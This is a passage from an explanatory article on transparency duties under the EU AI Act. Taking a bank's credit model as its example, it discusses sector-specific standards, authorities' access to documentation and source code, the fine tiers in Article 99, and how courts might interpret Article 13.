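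In the February 2025 paper for CERRE, Schnurr proposed settling part of the question separately for each field. All providers would supply the same three kinds of information: what the system can and can't do, what could make it go wrong, and how to interpret its outputs. They could use "model cards", short standard summaries of a model's purpose and performance. Guidelines or standards for each field would then determine whether interpreting individual outputs is essential and, if so, whether the provider needs an interpretable model or a post-hoc method. Their writers would have to consider whether the methods work in that field, how much they lower accuracy, and whether they reduce the particular risk.

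A test like the one with the 40 loan officers might be compulsory under a standard for lending but not under one for surgical robots. Schnurr also suggests common test data for each field, which would let a bank compare two products directly, and regular feedback from deployers. If the bank's officers kept misreading the model's output, the company would find out and correct the instructions for all its customers.

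This fits the Act's wording, because "appropriate" transparency depends on what the system is for. The drafts of prEN 18229 take the opposite approach, with a stated scope that is "not specific to any particular sector". Sector standards would also take time that JTC 21 doesn't have before December 2027, and firms in each field would probably have even more influence over them. Commission guidelines with worked examples for lending and recruitment would be quicker, and they would at least come from a public institution.

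### What authorities can see

A market surveillance authority doesn't have to rely on the instructions for use. For a credit model used by a bank, the authority will normally be the national financial regulator. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including a loan applicant, can complain to it.

| Who | Technical documentation | Training and test data | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (deployer) | Only if its contract says so | Only if its contract says so | Only if its contract says so |
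| Equality, data protection and similar bodies | Yes, if their work requires it | Not directly, but they can request tests of the system | No |
| Outside assessor, where there is one | Yes | Yes, as far as necessary | No |
| Market surveillance authority | Yes | Yes | On a reasoned request, as a last resort |

The authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and if tests and audits based on the other material have proved insufficient. The Commission's 2021 draft gave outside assessors access to source code too. Söderlund suspects that the legislators removed that access because companies didn't trust the assessors to keep secrets.

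Söderlund calls this arrangement "qualified transparency", a term from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. A trusted body sees everything it needs and must keep it confidential, so the company can't cite trade secrets to refuse, but the credit model's 600 trees are still just as hard to follow.

Source code may therefore be less useful to the authority than a working copy of the model. The general EU regulation on market surveillance allows authorities to obtain samples of a product and reverse-engineer them, so the authority could run thousands of test applications itself. It could then compare the results with the company's documentation to check whether the manual described them accurately.

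Söderlund doubts that authorities will always have the means or the will to do this. They have to supervise banned practices, high-risk systems and disclosure duties at once, and many of the authorities that enforce the GDPR have been short of money. More than 60% of EU companies that try to hire IT specialists have trouble finding them, and public bodies usually pay less. Some governments might also keep their authorities weak to attract AI companies. As a result, the level of transparency in practice could differ between countries, even though the same Article 13 applies in all of them.

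Söderlund also asks whether explanation algorithms are reliable enough for an authority to base its assessment on them. Söderlund reads the 2019 ethics guidelines as suggesting that systems should be interpretable, but the guidelines are voluntary, and Söderlund accepts that the Act doesn't expressly forbid highly complex models if their providers can demonstrate compliance.

### Fines

Article 99(4) of the AI Act sets the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It doesn't list Article 13, but it does list Article 16, which requires providers to ensure that their systems meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The 7% maximum often mentioned in reports on the Act, or €35 million if higher, applies to the practices banned by Article 5. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can lead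 to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

If the software company is large, with a turnover of €2 billion, it risks a fine of up to €60 million for selling a credit model that officers can't interpret. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures is the limit, so a firm with a turnover of €40 million risks at most €1.2 million. The bank faces the same 3% tier if it breaches its own duties under Article 26. Article 86 isn't on the list, so national law determines the penalties for refusing an applicant an explanation.

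These fines are maximums, and authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and whether it was deliberate. A company that tested its tool carefully but set its transparency standard slightly too low would be in a much better position than one that never checked whether officers understood the output. An order to withdraw the product would harm many providers more than the fine.

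Under Article 82, an authority must also require the company to act when a compliant system still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider may therefore be unable to keep selling a discriminatory model even if it followed every harmonised standard.

### The courts

If the regulator orders the company to withdraw the credit model, the company can challenge the order in a national court. That court can ask the Court of Justice what "sufficiently transparent" means, and the answer will bind authorities throughout the EU, even if it conflicts with the standards and guidelines.

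The Court can also interpret the standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. If the future standard on transparency required "adequate support" for interpreting outputs, judges could decide what that phrase means.

Courts only decide the cases that reach them, and they would probably avoid setting a numerical threshold. In its rulings on the GDPR right to an explanation, the Court described what the person must be able to understand and left the national court to apply this to the facts. A judgment on Article 13 might hold that a loan officer must be able to recognise when a refusal is unreliable, without ruling on whether it is enough that 34 out of 40 officers can. The high-risk rules do not apply to credit models until December 2027, and before a case could reach the Court, an authority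 would have to investigate a provider and decide to act against it. Companies will probably sell systems under their own reading of Article 13 for several years before the Court interprets it.
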